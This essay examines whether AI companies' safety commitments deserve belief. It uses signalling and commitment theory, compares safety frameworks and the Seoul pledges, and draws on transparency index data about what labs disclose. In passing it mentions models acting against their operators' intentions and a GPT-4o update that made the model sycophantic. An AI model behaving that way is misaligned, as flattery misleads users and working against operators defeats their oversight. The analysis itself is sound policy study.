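# The credibility of AI companies' safety commitments, and the role of secrecy

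## What do AI companies promise about safety, and why is it hard to check?

AI safety commitments are public statements by companies that build advanced AI about what they will or will not do to limit its dangers. They mostly address severe dangers, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon, breaking into critical computer systems, or acting against the intentions of the people running it. Most of the leading companies have made such commitments since 2023, nearly always voluntarily, while competing for customers and capital and keeping much of what they know about their models private. Whether outsiders have good reason to believe the commitments is therefore an open question, and the answer may differ by company or by promise.

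### The companies and their documents

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. There is no official list, but the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, covers nine companies. Five are American or American-owned: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse Spark) and xAI (Grok). *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) calls xAI "SpaceXAI". DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) are Chinese, and Mistral is French.

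A company's central safety document is its safety framework, a published policy on how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its models. Most frameworks work in roughly the same way. The company names a dangerous ability in advance, tests its models for it, and promises to have stronger protections ready by the time a model has that ability, or else to hold the model back. For example, one threshold in the 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reaches this threshold needs a higher standard of protection.

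AI companies' safety frameworks differ in what they cover. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities and came up with the idea of such policies, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve included measures to prevent misuse of a released model, but only nine set capability thresholds. Nine stated conditions under which the company would hold back a release, and eight stated conditions under which it would stop developing a model.

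The protections themselves are called safeguards. One is a filter that blocks requests for instructions on growing a dangerous virus. Another is the security around a model's weights, the huge file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone who steals that file can run the model without the company's filters.

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card (or "model card") reporting the tests it ran and the safeguards it applied. In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic reported trials of how much the model helped novices with weapons-related biology, tests of how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and results on a public benchmark of laboratory questions.

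Anthropic also issues Risk Reports under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July. In a Risk Report, the company assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it is going ahead. If a system card records that a model did very well on virology questions and that filters caught nearly all the dangerous requests in testing, the company must then argue in the Risk Report that the remaining danger is acceptable. The policy covers outside review and what the company may redact before publication. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a say in the company's governance, the power to request an outside review and to approve the choice of reviewers.

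### From the White House to Seoul, and since

Most of the big AI companies first shared a set of safety commitments in July 2023, when seven of them made voluntary promises to the Biden administration on matters from testing before release to protecting model weights. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the seven as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the promises as a bridge to government action, so even the administration did not regard them as enough by themselves.

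On 19 September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which was also the first safety framework from any major AI company. Anthropic explained the need for one with an imaginary car industry in which each new model might develop a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. A company in that position has to keep checking for such powers and decide beforehand what to do when one appears. The policy borrowed its structure from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic (2023) described level 1 systems, such as a chess program, as posing no meaningful catastrophic risk. Level 2 covered the chatbots of the day, which showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but provided nothing more useful than a search engine could. Level 3 was for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Level 4 was not yet defined, but Anthropic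 promised to define it before reaching level 3.

Anthropic (2023) called its policy a "public commitment" and defined the catastrophes it covered as harms such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly caused and that could not have happened without it. The company also acknowledged that the policy implied a temporary pause in training if its models advanced faster than its ability to protect them. It has since rewritten that pledge.

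Eight months later, companies began promising frameworks to governments. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to state in it which risks the company would treat as intolerable. If nothing could reduce a risk far enough, they promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

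That wording is strong, but the commitments on openness are weaker. Signatories promise to be open with the public about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess their risks and compliance, so a company that involved no outsiders could keep this promise by saying so.

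Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, about ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere, Naver, G42, Nvidia and Magic, a small coding-model company. Nvidia and Magic were later signatories, so ten of the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul had done what they said. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the rest. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had not published a framework, nor had the later signatories 01.AI and MiniMax. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

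The count has held since then. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, also counted Anthropic and eleven others in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its analysis of the policy's 2026 overhaul. "At least twelve" is the safer wording, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the field, used it when noting that the number had more than doubled in a year. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that five of the nine companies in its index had signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Z.ai and Mistral had signed but not published frameworks, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed.

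California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so part of what was a voluntary promise is now a legal duty. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the reviewers behind the Future of Life Institute's index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause.

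### What an outsider can see

In 2023 Anthropic likened its policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before they sell a product. The comparison is fair for the testing itself, but outsiders can repeat a carmaker's tests more easily than an AI company's. A road-safety laboratory can buy a car and crash it. Outsiders can buy access to a chatbot, and researchers regularly try to get past its filters, but they ordinarily cannot buy the version without filters, where a dangerous ability would show most clearly. They also do not see the tests that the company ran but left out of the system card, the models that its staff use before any release, or the record of the meeting at which someone decided that a worrying result was good enough.

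The public depends on what a company publishes about safety, and when. In the spring of 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results for the model. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* pointed out that in those weeks it was unclear whether Google had tested the model for safety at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 at about the same time with no system card. Both companies may have done careful work, but outsiders can't tell a careful company from a careless one when neither publishes anything.

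Publishing safety tests doesn't always let outsiders check a company's claims. OpenAI released its biology tests for o1-preview, a 2024 model, but an independent analyst who reviewed them could not tell from the multiple-choice questions whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told Transformer that the companies both do the homework and grade it.

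Independent graders also rely on what companies tell them. The Future of Life Institute assembles public documents and sends each company a questionnaire, which five of the nine companies answered in 2026. Its entry for Anthropic on the Seoul commitments lists most of the policies and safeguards in the company's framework as fully in operation, based on Anthropic's reply to the questionnaire. The institute is open about this, and the reply may well be accurate, but a reader could mistake the company's own account for an outside finding.

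The promises also change, which makes them harder to check. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Anthropic said at the outset that it would revise the document often, and all twelve frameworks that METR studied provide for updates, which is sensible in a field that moves this fast. But anyone who wants to know whether Anthropic kept its promise on a given day must first find out which version applied then. Anthropic does keep the old versions available for people to compare.

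There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. Publishing a full list of the questions that get past a filter would help the people the filter is meant to stop. But the companies' control over the evidence may be weakening slightly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

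### Three things to doubt

An AI company might promise not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon unless its filters reliably block that help. A sceptic who says "I don't believe it" could mean three different things.

A sceptic may suspect that a company made a safety promise to please regulators and recruits, and intends to drop it as soon as keeping it becomes expensive. Critics call this safety washing. Intentions are hard to observe, so the useful evidence is mostly indirect, such as what the company has given up so far to keep the promise.

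A sceptic may also accept that a company is sincere but doubt that it will keep its promises. A rival may announce a launch date, the testing team may get one week instead of the five it wanted, or a large customer may ask for an exemption from a safety filter. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, told Transformer in 2025 that if dangerous abilities arrived within a few years, companies would probably end up breaking their safety policies, at least in spirit, because they would not have time to prepare the protections. Conversely, a cynical company may keep its word to the letter because a law or a large customer leaves it no choice.

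Finally, a safety commitment may be inadequate even if the company means it and keeps it, because someone may get past a filter or the tests may miss a dangerous ability. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of the 2026 edition of the expert review, notes that tests before release do not always predict how a system behaves in the real world. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, and Anthropic's scored highest, at only 35 percent. The score measures what the policy contains, so it would be the same even if Anthropic followed every line.

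*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) similarly distinguishes effectiveness (whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it) from adherence (whether the company will follow it). It adds assurance (whether third parties can tell), but has no separate category for sincerity. That may not matter much to a regulator with the power to compel companies, but it matters a good deal to a member of the public deciding today whether to rely on a promise about next year's model, because nobody can yet check whether the company kept it.

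Credibility depends mainly on sincerity and performance. Adequacy is largely a technical question, and two people who agree that a company is honest can still disagree about whether its filters work. But adequacy matters to credibility in two ways. First, a promise can be so loose that keeping it would protect nobody, and then a perfect record of keeping it means little. Second, companies sometimes ask the public to accept that their safeguards are adequate, as when a Risk Report concludes that the remaining danger is low enough to go ahead, and even an honest company can be wrong about that.

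## What makes a safety promise believable?

Outsiders cannot see whether an AI company is sincere, but they can ask whether a careless company would have made the same promise. If it would have, the promise is no evidence that the company is careful. Economists have studied versions of this problem since the 1950s, often using house buyers and job applicants as examples, and much of what they found also applies to AI companies.

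### When talk is cheap

Cheap talk is a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. It can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability, and Rayco, a company that doesn't know it and has a demanding job and an undemanding job to fill. If Sally would be bored in the undemanding job if she had high ability, and miserable in the demanding one if she had low ability, she has no reason to lie and Rayco can simply ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor how well she does it, Sally will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and Rayco will learn nothing from her answer.

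A company making a safety promise usually wants regulators, customers and recruits to think it careful, whether or not it is. *Lecture 4*, from an MIT course on game theory (Wolitzky, 2024), shows that whenever a speaker always wants the same response from the listener, cheap talk conveys nothing in equilibrium, a stable pattern in which neither side could do better by changing its behaviour.

Most real cases fall between Sally's two. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker whose interests partly match the listener's. The speaker reports only the range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, the listener can learn more when their interests are closer. So an AI company's words deserve more belief when the company would also suffer if the listener got things wrong. A company that warns a hospital not to use its chatbot for drug doses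 is probably telling the truth, since it loses business by saying so and would lose more if a patient died. A company that assures a regulator that its new model needs no more testing gains from being believed whether or not the claim is true.

Farrell and Rabin also note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests. Some companies presumably mean what they say even when lying would benefit them, but outsiders can't tell which ones from the words alone.

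### Signals that a careless company would not send

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when an action can be informative even though words are not. In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer can't tell which are which before hiring. Anyone can get an education, but an amount *y* costs the less productive applicants *y*, in money and effort, and the more productive ones only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, *y*\*, and 1 to everyone else.

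An applicant who doesn't study ends up with 1. A less productive applicant who studies ends up with 2 − *y*\*, and so doesn't study if *y*\* is above 1. A more productive applicant who studies ends up with 2 − *y*\*/2, and so studies if *y*\* is below 2. If the employer sets the bar anywhere between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants study. With a bar of 1.5, for instance, studying leaves the less productive applicant with 0.5 and the more productive one with 1.25. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, and it works as a signal only because it costs the less productive applicants twice as much.

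The same reasoning gives a condition for safety measures. A costly signal separates careful companies from careless ones if:

*cost to a careful company < benefit of being believed < cost to a careless company*

A safety promise is more believable when backing it is harder for a careless company than for a careful one. Expense alone doesn't ensure this. A $10 million gift to safety research costs every company the same, and a careless company will happily pay if a good reputation is worth $20 million to it. Letting outside inspectors read all the safety test records would take up some of a careful company's staff time and cause some worry about leaks, but a careless company would also have to explain why half the tests are missing.

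Suppose there are 200 AI companies, half of them careful and half careless. An outsider who knows nothing else about a company should give it a 50% chance of being careful. If all 200 sign a pledge that requires nothing of them, the chance for any signatory is still 50%. But if 90% of the careful companies and 30% of the careless ones let inspectors in, that group contains 90 careful companies and 30 careless ones. A company that lets inspectors in therefore has a 90 in 120 chance of being careful, or 75%.

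| What the company does (invented figures) | Careful companies that do it | Careless companies that do it | Chance that a company that does it is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a free pledge | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Takes a costly step | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Takes a step that careless companies find much costlier | 90% | 5% | about 95% |

The outsider's confidence depends most on how rarely careless companies take the step. Careful companies take it equally often in the last two rows, but confidence rises from 75% to about 95% because fewer careless companies do. Refusing is also informative, since only 10 of the 80 companies that keep the inspectors out in the middle case, or 12.5%, are careful. Confidence also depends on the outsider's starting estimate. An outsider who began by thinking that only one company in five was careful would reach 43% in the middle case, so two reasonable people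 can see the same company take the same step and still disagree about whether it is careful.

Nobody has real figures to put in this table. In Spence's model, an employer hires repeatedly, learns how productive each worker is, and corrects its beliefs. By contrast, there are only about nine frontier AI developers, and the public might not find out that one was careless until something had gone badly wrong. Anyone who judges them has to estimate how often a careless company would take a given step, mostly by considering what the company would have to give up to take it.

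### Promises that bind

A signal helps outsiders work out what a company is like, while a commitment changes the company's incentives, so it can work even on a careless company. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that $16,000 is the limit. The buyer could claim this whether or not it was true, so the seller has little reason to believe it. If the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, forfeiting $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000, paying more becomes a bad deal for the buyer, and a seller who can see the bet has to take the limit seriously. However, the seller could pay the third person to call off the bet. Any promise has the same weakness if someone who can waive it is willing to do so, and a company that has made a promise only to itself can waive it whenever it likes.

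Often a company has nothing to pledge but its reputation. Schelling points out that such a pledge works only if people know both what was promised and what happened. This is a serious problem for AI companies, which publicize their promises but keep most of the evidence about compliance to themselves.

Loopholes weaken a commitment once others can see them. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the rest. But it had not set baseline amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether a country's aid had been raised or cut, and Schelling notes that the plan "suffered from implausibility". AI safety frameworks have the same problem when they use words such as "significantly". A company may promise stronger protection once its model can significantly help someone make a weapon. If the test results are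 borderline, the company's own employees decide whether the help is significant, at a time when the company is waiting to launch the model.

Some promises are hard to check however clearly a company words them. An employee can promise not to steal from the stockroom, but the employer sees only how much stock is missing. Schelling suggests attaching the promise to something observable, even if it isn't quite what matters. Another solution is to give someone the power to punish a breach. Corporations have a legal right to be sued, and Schelling writes that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". Nobody would lend money to a company that no court could force to repay it.

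He also suggests building trust through small promises before relying on large ones. An AI company could do this by keeping a promise to publish every system card on the day of release. That would build some trust, but less than it might seem, because publishing on time requires little sacrifice. A company that always does so may still abandon a promise if keeping it would mean losing a year's lead over its rivals.

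### From house buyers to AI companies

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek sorted the costly signals that governments send one another into four types, based on when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these types to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study for CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University.

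A company incurs sunk costs at the start and can't recover them, as when it builds large testing facilities. Instalment costs come later, such as the continuing expense of letting others verify how the company uses its chips. Reducible costs also come at the start, but the company can earn them back by following through. CSET gives the example of investing in models whose inner workings people can interpret. Tying hands, such as publicly committing to test every model, costs nothing unless the company backs down.

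Most AI safety promises tie a company's hands by exposing it to a penalty if it breaks them, so a promise is only about as credible as the penalty is severe. A pledge is weak if the company can drop it and suffer only a week of bad press. Instalment costs, which the sender pays over time, have a related weakness. Quek points out that the sender may stop paying. If a company announces that it will fund a safety team generously for five years, outsiders still have to decide whether to believe it about years two to five.

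Quek also ran experiments on how much each type of signal improved the sender's credibility. Sunk costs, instalment costs and tied hands helped only when the cost was high, while reducible costs helped even when it was low. The experiments concerned governments, and they measured whether people believed a signal, not whether they were right to. Still, a modest grant or a new advisory panel would probably do little to make an AI company more credible.

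Imbrie, Daniels and Toner found an example of instalment costs at Anthropic, which held back its first chatbot, Claude, until a rival had released something similarly capable, and gave up possible revenue in the meantime. They thought the system card that OpenAI published for GPT-4 was a less successful signal. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may see the costs of a signal differently from governments, and that not every signal is intentional. A company may delay a model for safety or because it is short of chips, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

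Earlier work aimed to make the claims themselves easier to check, so that outsiders have less need to guess at motives. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report by 59 authors from companies, universities and think tanks, observes that airline passengers trust the laws, institutions and technology behind air travel, rather than aircraft makers' safety advertising. The report recommends that AI developers make "verifiable claims", meaning statements that could turn out to be false and that people can test with evidence and argument.

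"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" recommends ten ways to make AI developers' claims easier to verify. The institutional ones are outside audits, red teaming (in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses), rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and sharing information about accidents. The software ones are audit trails that record how a company built and used a system, research on interpreting models, and techniques for training on data without exposing it. For hardware, the report recommends secure chips, precise measurement of the computing power each project uses, and public money for computing so that academics can test companies' claims.

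Brundage and colleagues also borrow a method from the nuclear and aviation industries, which split a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. The same method is useful for reading a system card. For example, a company might claim that its model gives novices no real help with biological weapons, and cite as evidence a trial in which students with the model did no better than students without it. The argument connecting the two is that the students resemble the people who might attempt an attack and tried as hard and for as long as those people would. This unstated argument may well be the weakest part, though readers tend to look at the trial result.

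When outsiders can verify what a company discloses, the company can keep quiet but can't get away with lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a paper in economic theory, distinguishes this from cheap talk. Brundage and colleagues concede, however, that nobody can verify every important claim, and that a developer can make verifiable claims and still be untrustworthy in other ways.

Newer proposals put more weight on access to confidential evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for outside auditors to verify companies' safety and security claims using non-public information, and to keep checking as systems change. It proposes several levels of assurance, so that readers could tell a light review from a deep one. It also describes how developers can influence when today's reviews happen, what they cover and what reviewers may publish. A favourable review is less convincing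 when the developer has this influence.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* grades a company's whole policy from A to F on seven criteria, which fall into three groups. Effectiveness covers credibility (the evidence that the measures reduce risk) and robustness (whether they leave room for error). Adherence covers feasibility, compliance, and the empowerment of the staff in charge. Assurance covers transparency and external scrutiny. The rubric breaks these criteria into 21 indicators, such as whether the policy has safety margins and whether safety staff are free from interference by the product team. "Credibility" here is narrower than in everyday use, since a company could get an A for it without intending to follow its policy.

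Graders could apply the rubric through surveys, rounds of expert discussion, or audits with confidential access. Only auditors would be likely to learn much about compliance or empowerment, because a published policy reveals little about whose view prevails inside the company. The rubric covers whether staff who ignore the policy face discipline, but none of its 21 indicators covers whether anyone outside can penalise the company. Regular revision also counts in a policy's favour, which conflicts somewhat with Schelling's advice to leave as little discretion as possible. A company should be free to replace a test that has stopped working, but its promise means little if it can also lower the level of protection whenever that becomes inconvenient.

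### Six criteria for a safety promise

The following list combines ideas from the work above, and no single author proposes it. Cost comes from Spence, and specificity, observability, durability and consequence come mainly from Schelling. Independent checking comes from the literature on verification and audits. The examples are illustrations, and two come from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which turned the companies' 2023 promises into items that outsiders could score.

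| Criterion | A promise passes if, for example | A promise fails if, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity: people would recognise a failure | The company names the test, the score and what it will do if a model reaches it | The company will take "appropriate measures" |
| Observability: outsiders can see whether the company kept it | The company opens a bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws) to the public | The company runs a programme to catch disloyal staff, which only insiders can see |
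| Cost: keeping it means giving something up | The company holds back a finished model while customers wait | The company promises what it was going to do anyway |
| Durability: the company can't drop it at will | Any weakening needs the consent of an outside body | Management can rewrite it the week before a launch |
| Independent checking: someone the company doesn't control has seen the evidence | A reviewer with full access publishes without the company's approval | The company summarises a review that nobody else may read |
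| Consequence: someone else can penalise a breach | A regulator can fine the company | The company apologises and carries on |

A promise can deserve belief without passing all six criteria. If a regulator inspects a company every month and fines it heavily for breaches, outsiders needn't care much whether the company is sincere. If a company has already held a model back for three months, the durability of that decision no longer matters, because nobody can undo the delay. But meeting the other criteria can't make up for a promise being too vague to break, because an inspector would have nothing to inspect and a court would have nothing to enforce. So it makes little sense to compare promises by how many criteria they pass. The grading rubric has the same problem. According to its own text, a framework with an F for both credibility and robustness would deserve no praise even if it got an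 A for everything else.

Some of the criteria also conflict. A precise promise is easier to check but easier to game, because a company can train a model to do well on the named test while the danger the test is meant to measure grows. More openness can help attackers as well as critics, and CSET lists the tension between transparency, privacy and security among the drawbacks of signalling.

*AI Lab Watch*, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, suggests some easier improvements. Companies should say which of their statements are plans and which are binding commitments, and show that they are doing what they announced. If a measure is worthwhile only when every leading company adopts it, a company can promise to adopt it once the others do, and explain what assurance it would need from them. A conditional promise is weaker than a unilateral one, but a company under pressure from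 rivals may be more likely to keep it.

### When a costly step misleads

Companies sometimes profit from steps that look like sacrifices. *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic published a 244-page system card in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic gave selected technology partners access so they could strengthen their defences first. It gave up sales, and a company that cared only about revenue might have released the model. But announcing that it had built a model too powerful to sell openly was also good advertising to investors and large customers.

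The strength of the signal depends on the net cost. If the publicity from withholding a model is worth more than the lost sales, a careless company would withhold it too, and outsiders in the invented example are back at 50%. Outsiders can't observe the net cost directly, but they can look for evidence of it, such as whether rivals took the business that the company turned away. Quiet sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than advertised ones, but outsiders are less likely to hear of them.

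Safety spending also partly reflects how much money a company has, since a rich, careless company can afford testing facilities that a poor, careful one can't. And a signal about one danger may be uninformative about another. Spence notes that education can be a good signal for some kinds of job and useless for others, because how hard it is to get may depend on one ability and not another. Likewise, a company that spends heavily on filters against biological weapons may be careless about protecting its model weights from theft.

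Signals can also become less informative over time. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how easily a company can fake a sign of good intentions, and how the sign's meaning changes once companies have a reason to fake it. For example, outsiders could reasonably take Anthropic's safety framework as some evidence of care in 2023, when no rival had one. Now that California requires these frameworks, having one is hardly evidence of care, and outsiders have to look at what is in it and whether the company follows it.

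Even perfect proof that a company is sincere would not show that it is good at safety. Suppose, to extend the invented example, that safeguards are adequate at 60% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones. An outsider who is 75% sure that a company is careful should put the chance of adequate safeguards at 50%. Becoming 95% sure would raise that estimate only to 58%, and complete certainty would raise it to 60%. Beyond that point, the outsider would learn more from evidence about the safeguards themselves than from further proof of good intentions.

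## What do companies keep secret, and which reasons hold up?

Outsiders who want evidence about an AI company's safeguards mostly have to get it from the company. The leading labs used to be fairly open. In 2020, OpenAI published the size of its GPT-3 model and the main sources of its training data. But its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the model's results on dozens of exams and no details of its size, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

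Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave competition as a stronger reason for secrecy than safety. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says...*, quotes him as saying "it is simply a competitive environment". Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*, quotes him from another interview as calling safety "not yet as salient a reason" as competition. Sutskever expected safety to become a stronger reason as models became more capable of harm. Mollman adds that some of the training data might be under copyright, a possible reason for secrecy that OpenAI hadn't given.

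OpenAI published a system card with the report and said it planned to give more technical details to third parties who could advise it on how much to make public. So even in 2023, OpenAI accepted that a good reason to withhold information from the public might not justify withholding it from chosen outsiders.

### What outsiders don't see

The fullest inventory of what AI companies keep secret comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities. (A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model.) The researchers check whether each company has made 100 specific items of information public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covered thirteen companies, including every frontier developer named earlier except Z.ai, which didn't reply to the researchers.

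| Information about the company's main model | Companies that published it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of ability tests, at release | 12 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Outside parties hired to assess risks | 5 |
| How far the training data overlaps with the test questions | 0 |
| A list of the safeguards built into the model | 8 |
| Evidence of how well those safeguards work | 3 |
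| Enough detail for outsiders to repeat the safeguard tests | 0 |
| Measures against theft of the model | 8 |
| Computing power used for the final training run | 2 |

Companies publish far more about what their models can do than about what could go wrong. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good results on ability tests attract customers, while bad results on risk tests may lead to lawsuits. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and IBM published evidence of how well their safeguards work.

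Incidents are harder to count, because nobody outside a company knows how many it has kept secret. The index has seven items on how companies monitor a model after release, including whether they disclose major security incidents and cases of misuse. OpenAI had published five of the seven and Anthropic four, while xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published none. Sometimes the public finds out anyway. In 2025, according to Transformer, OpenAI's tests failed to catch an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, but the model was in public use, so anyone could see how it behaved.

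Models that only a company's own staff use lack that safety net. The index doesn't cover them, since the researchers score each company on a released flagship model. A lab could therefore score well without mentioning that its engineers had been using a much stronger model for months. Such a model could still do harm if someone stole it or an employee misused it, and it could damage the company's own systems if it had wide permissions there.

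Companies have an ordinary commercial reason not to discuss unreleased models, since rivals would like to know what is coming. But that mostly justifies withholding names, features and launch dates, and only until the launch. Peter Wildeford told Transformer that companies should disclose dangerous abilities closer to when they notice them, so that the public has longer to prepare. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview shows that companies can do this. When a company hasn't announced a model, though, outsiders don't know there is anything to ask about.

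Internal disagreement may be what AI companies keep most secret. None of the index's 100 items covers whether safety staff objected to a release, or who overruled them. Some privacy is reasonable here, because people write less frankly when they expect their emails to become public. The US Federal Reserve faces the same problem with its interest-rate meetings, so it publishes the votes promptly and the full transcripts after about five years. An AI company could do something similar with its release decisions.

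### Three years of scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers 100 items and gives a company one point for each item it discloses. The items cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and what happens once people use it. Two researchers score each item independently, and the company can then challenge the result. In 2025 the researchers agreed 89% of the time.

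| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Risk and safeguard items published in 2025, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | 7 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | 2 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | 1 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | 0 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | 1 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | 0 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 | 3.5 |

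Among the six companies the researchers have scored every year, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out that Meta's score fell partly because it published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. The latest edition of the index is from December 2025, so it doesn't cover later disclosures.

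The averages exaggerate both the rise and the fall. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to fill in reports themselves, and many companies used them to disclose information for the first time. In 2025 the researchers made the test harder, keeping only nine of the 100 items unchanged, and added four companies that all scored badly. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49. Companies also became less willing to take part. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) had reports from 14 of the 19 companies contacted, while in 2025 only 7 of 23 agreed to write one. Anthropic did not, but it discussed its scores with the researchers.

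But some companies did stop publishing information they used to share. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but didn't name a provider in 2025. It had also explained how it enforces its usage rules, through automated filters, human reviewers, warnings and bans, but it said much less about enforcement for o3, its 2025 model. It is hard to see what OpenAI gained by withholding information that anyone could find in its older documents.

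A high total doesn't necessarily mean that a company is open about safety, because companies also gain points for publishing their water use. OpenAI scored well below Anthropic overall but published just as many of the ten items on risks and safeguards. IBM had the highest total, 95, but it may be a poor guide to how much a frontier developer could disclose without harming itself, because IBM estimated that it spent $10 million on the small model it described, and its business customers want to know what they are buying.

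### Which reasons justify which secrets?

**Trade secrets.** Anthropic's entry gives the same explanation for 27 of the 100 items, which is that the company keeps this proprietary information private to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google said more specifically that figures for computing power, combined with a model's size and architecture, could help competitors work out its approach. This is plausible, and it justifies keeping training methods from rivals until they have caught up or the methods are out of date.

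However, the trade-secret argument doesn't cover most safety results. A rival can't build a better model by learning that a filter misses 4% of dangerous requests. That figure might drive customers away, but this alone isn't a good reason to keep it secret. Even when a company does have trade secrets to protect, it can share them in confidence with a reviewer who doesn't work for a competitor and can be trusted not to reveal them.

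**Dangerous knowledge.** If a company tests whether its model can explain how to make a virus more infectious, the questions and the best answers may be dangerous. This is a strong reason to keep them from the public, perhaps permanently, since instructions for making a weapon don't go out of date as quickly as a training method. But it is a weak reason to hide the score, because a company can report that its model solved seven problems out of ten without publishing the solutions.

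The danger of a finding is also a poor reason to keep it from specialists, because greater danger strengthens the case for telling people who can help address it. Transformer argues that a company whose model can explain new routes to biological weapons should tell biosecurity experts and government officials immediately.

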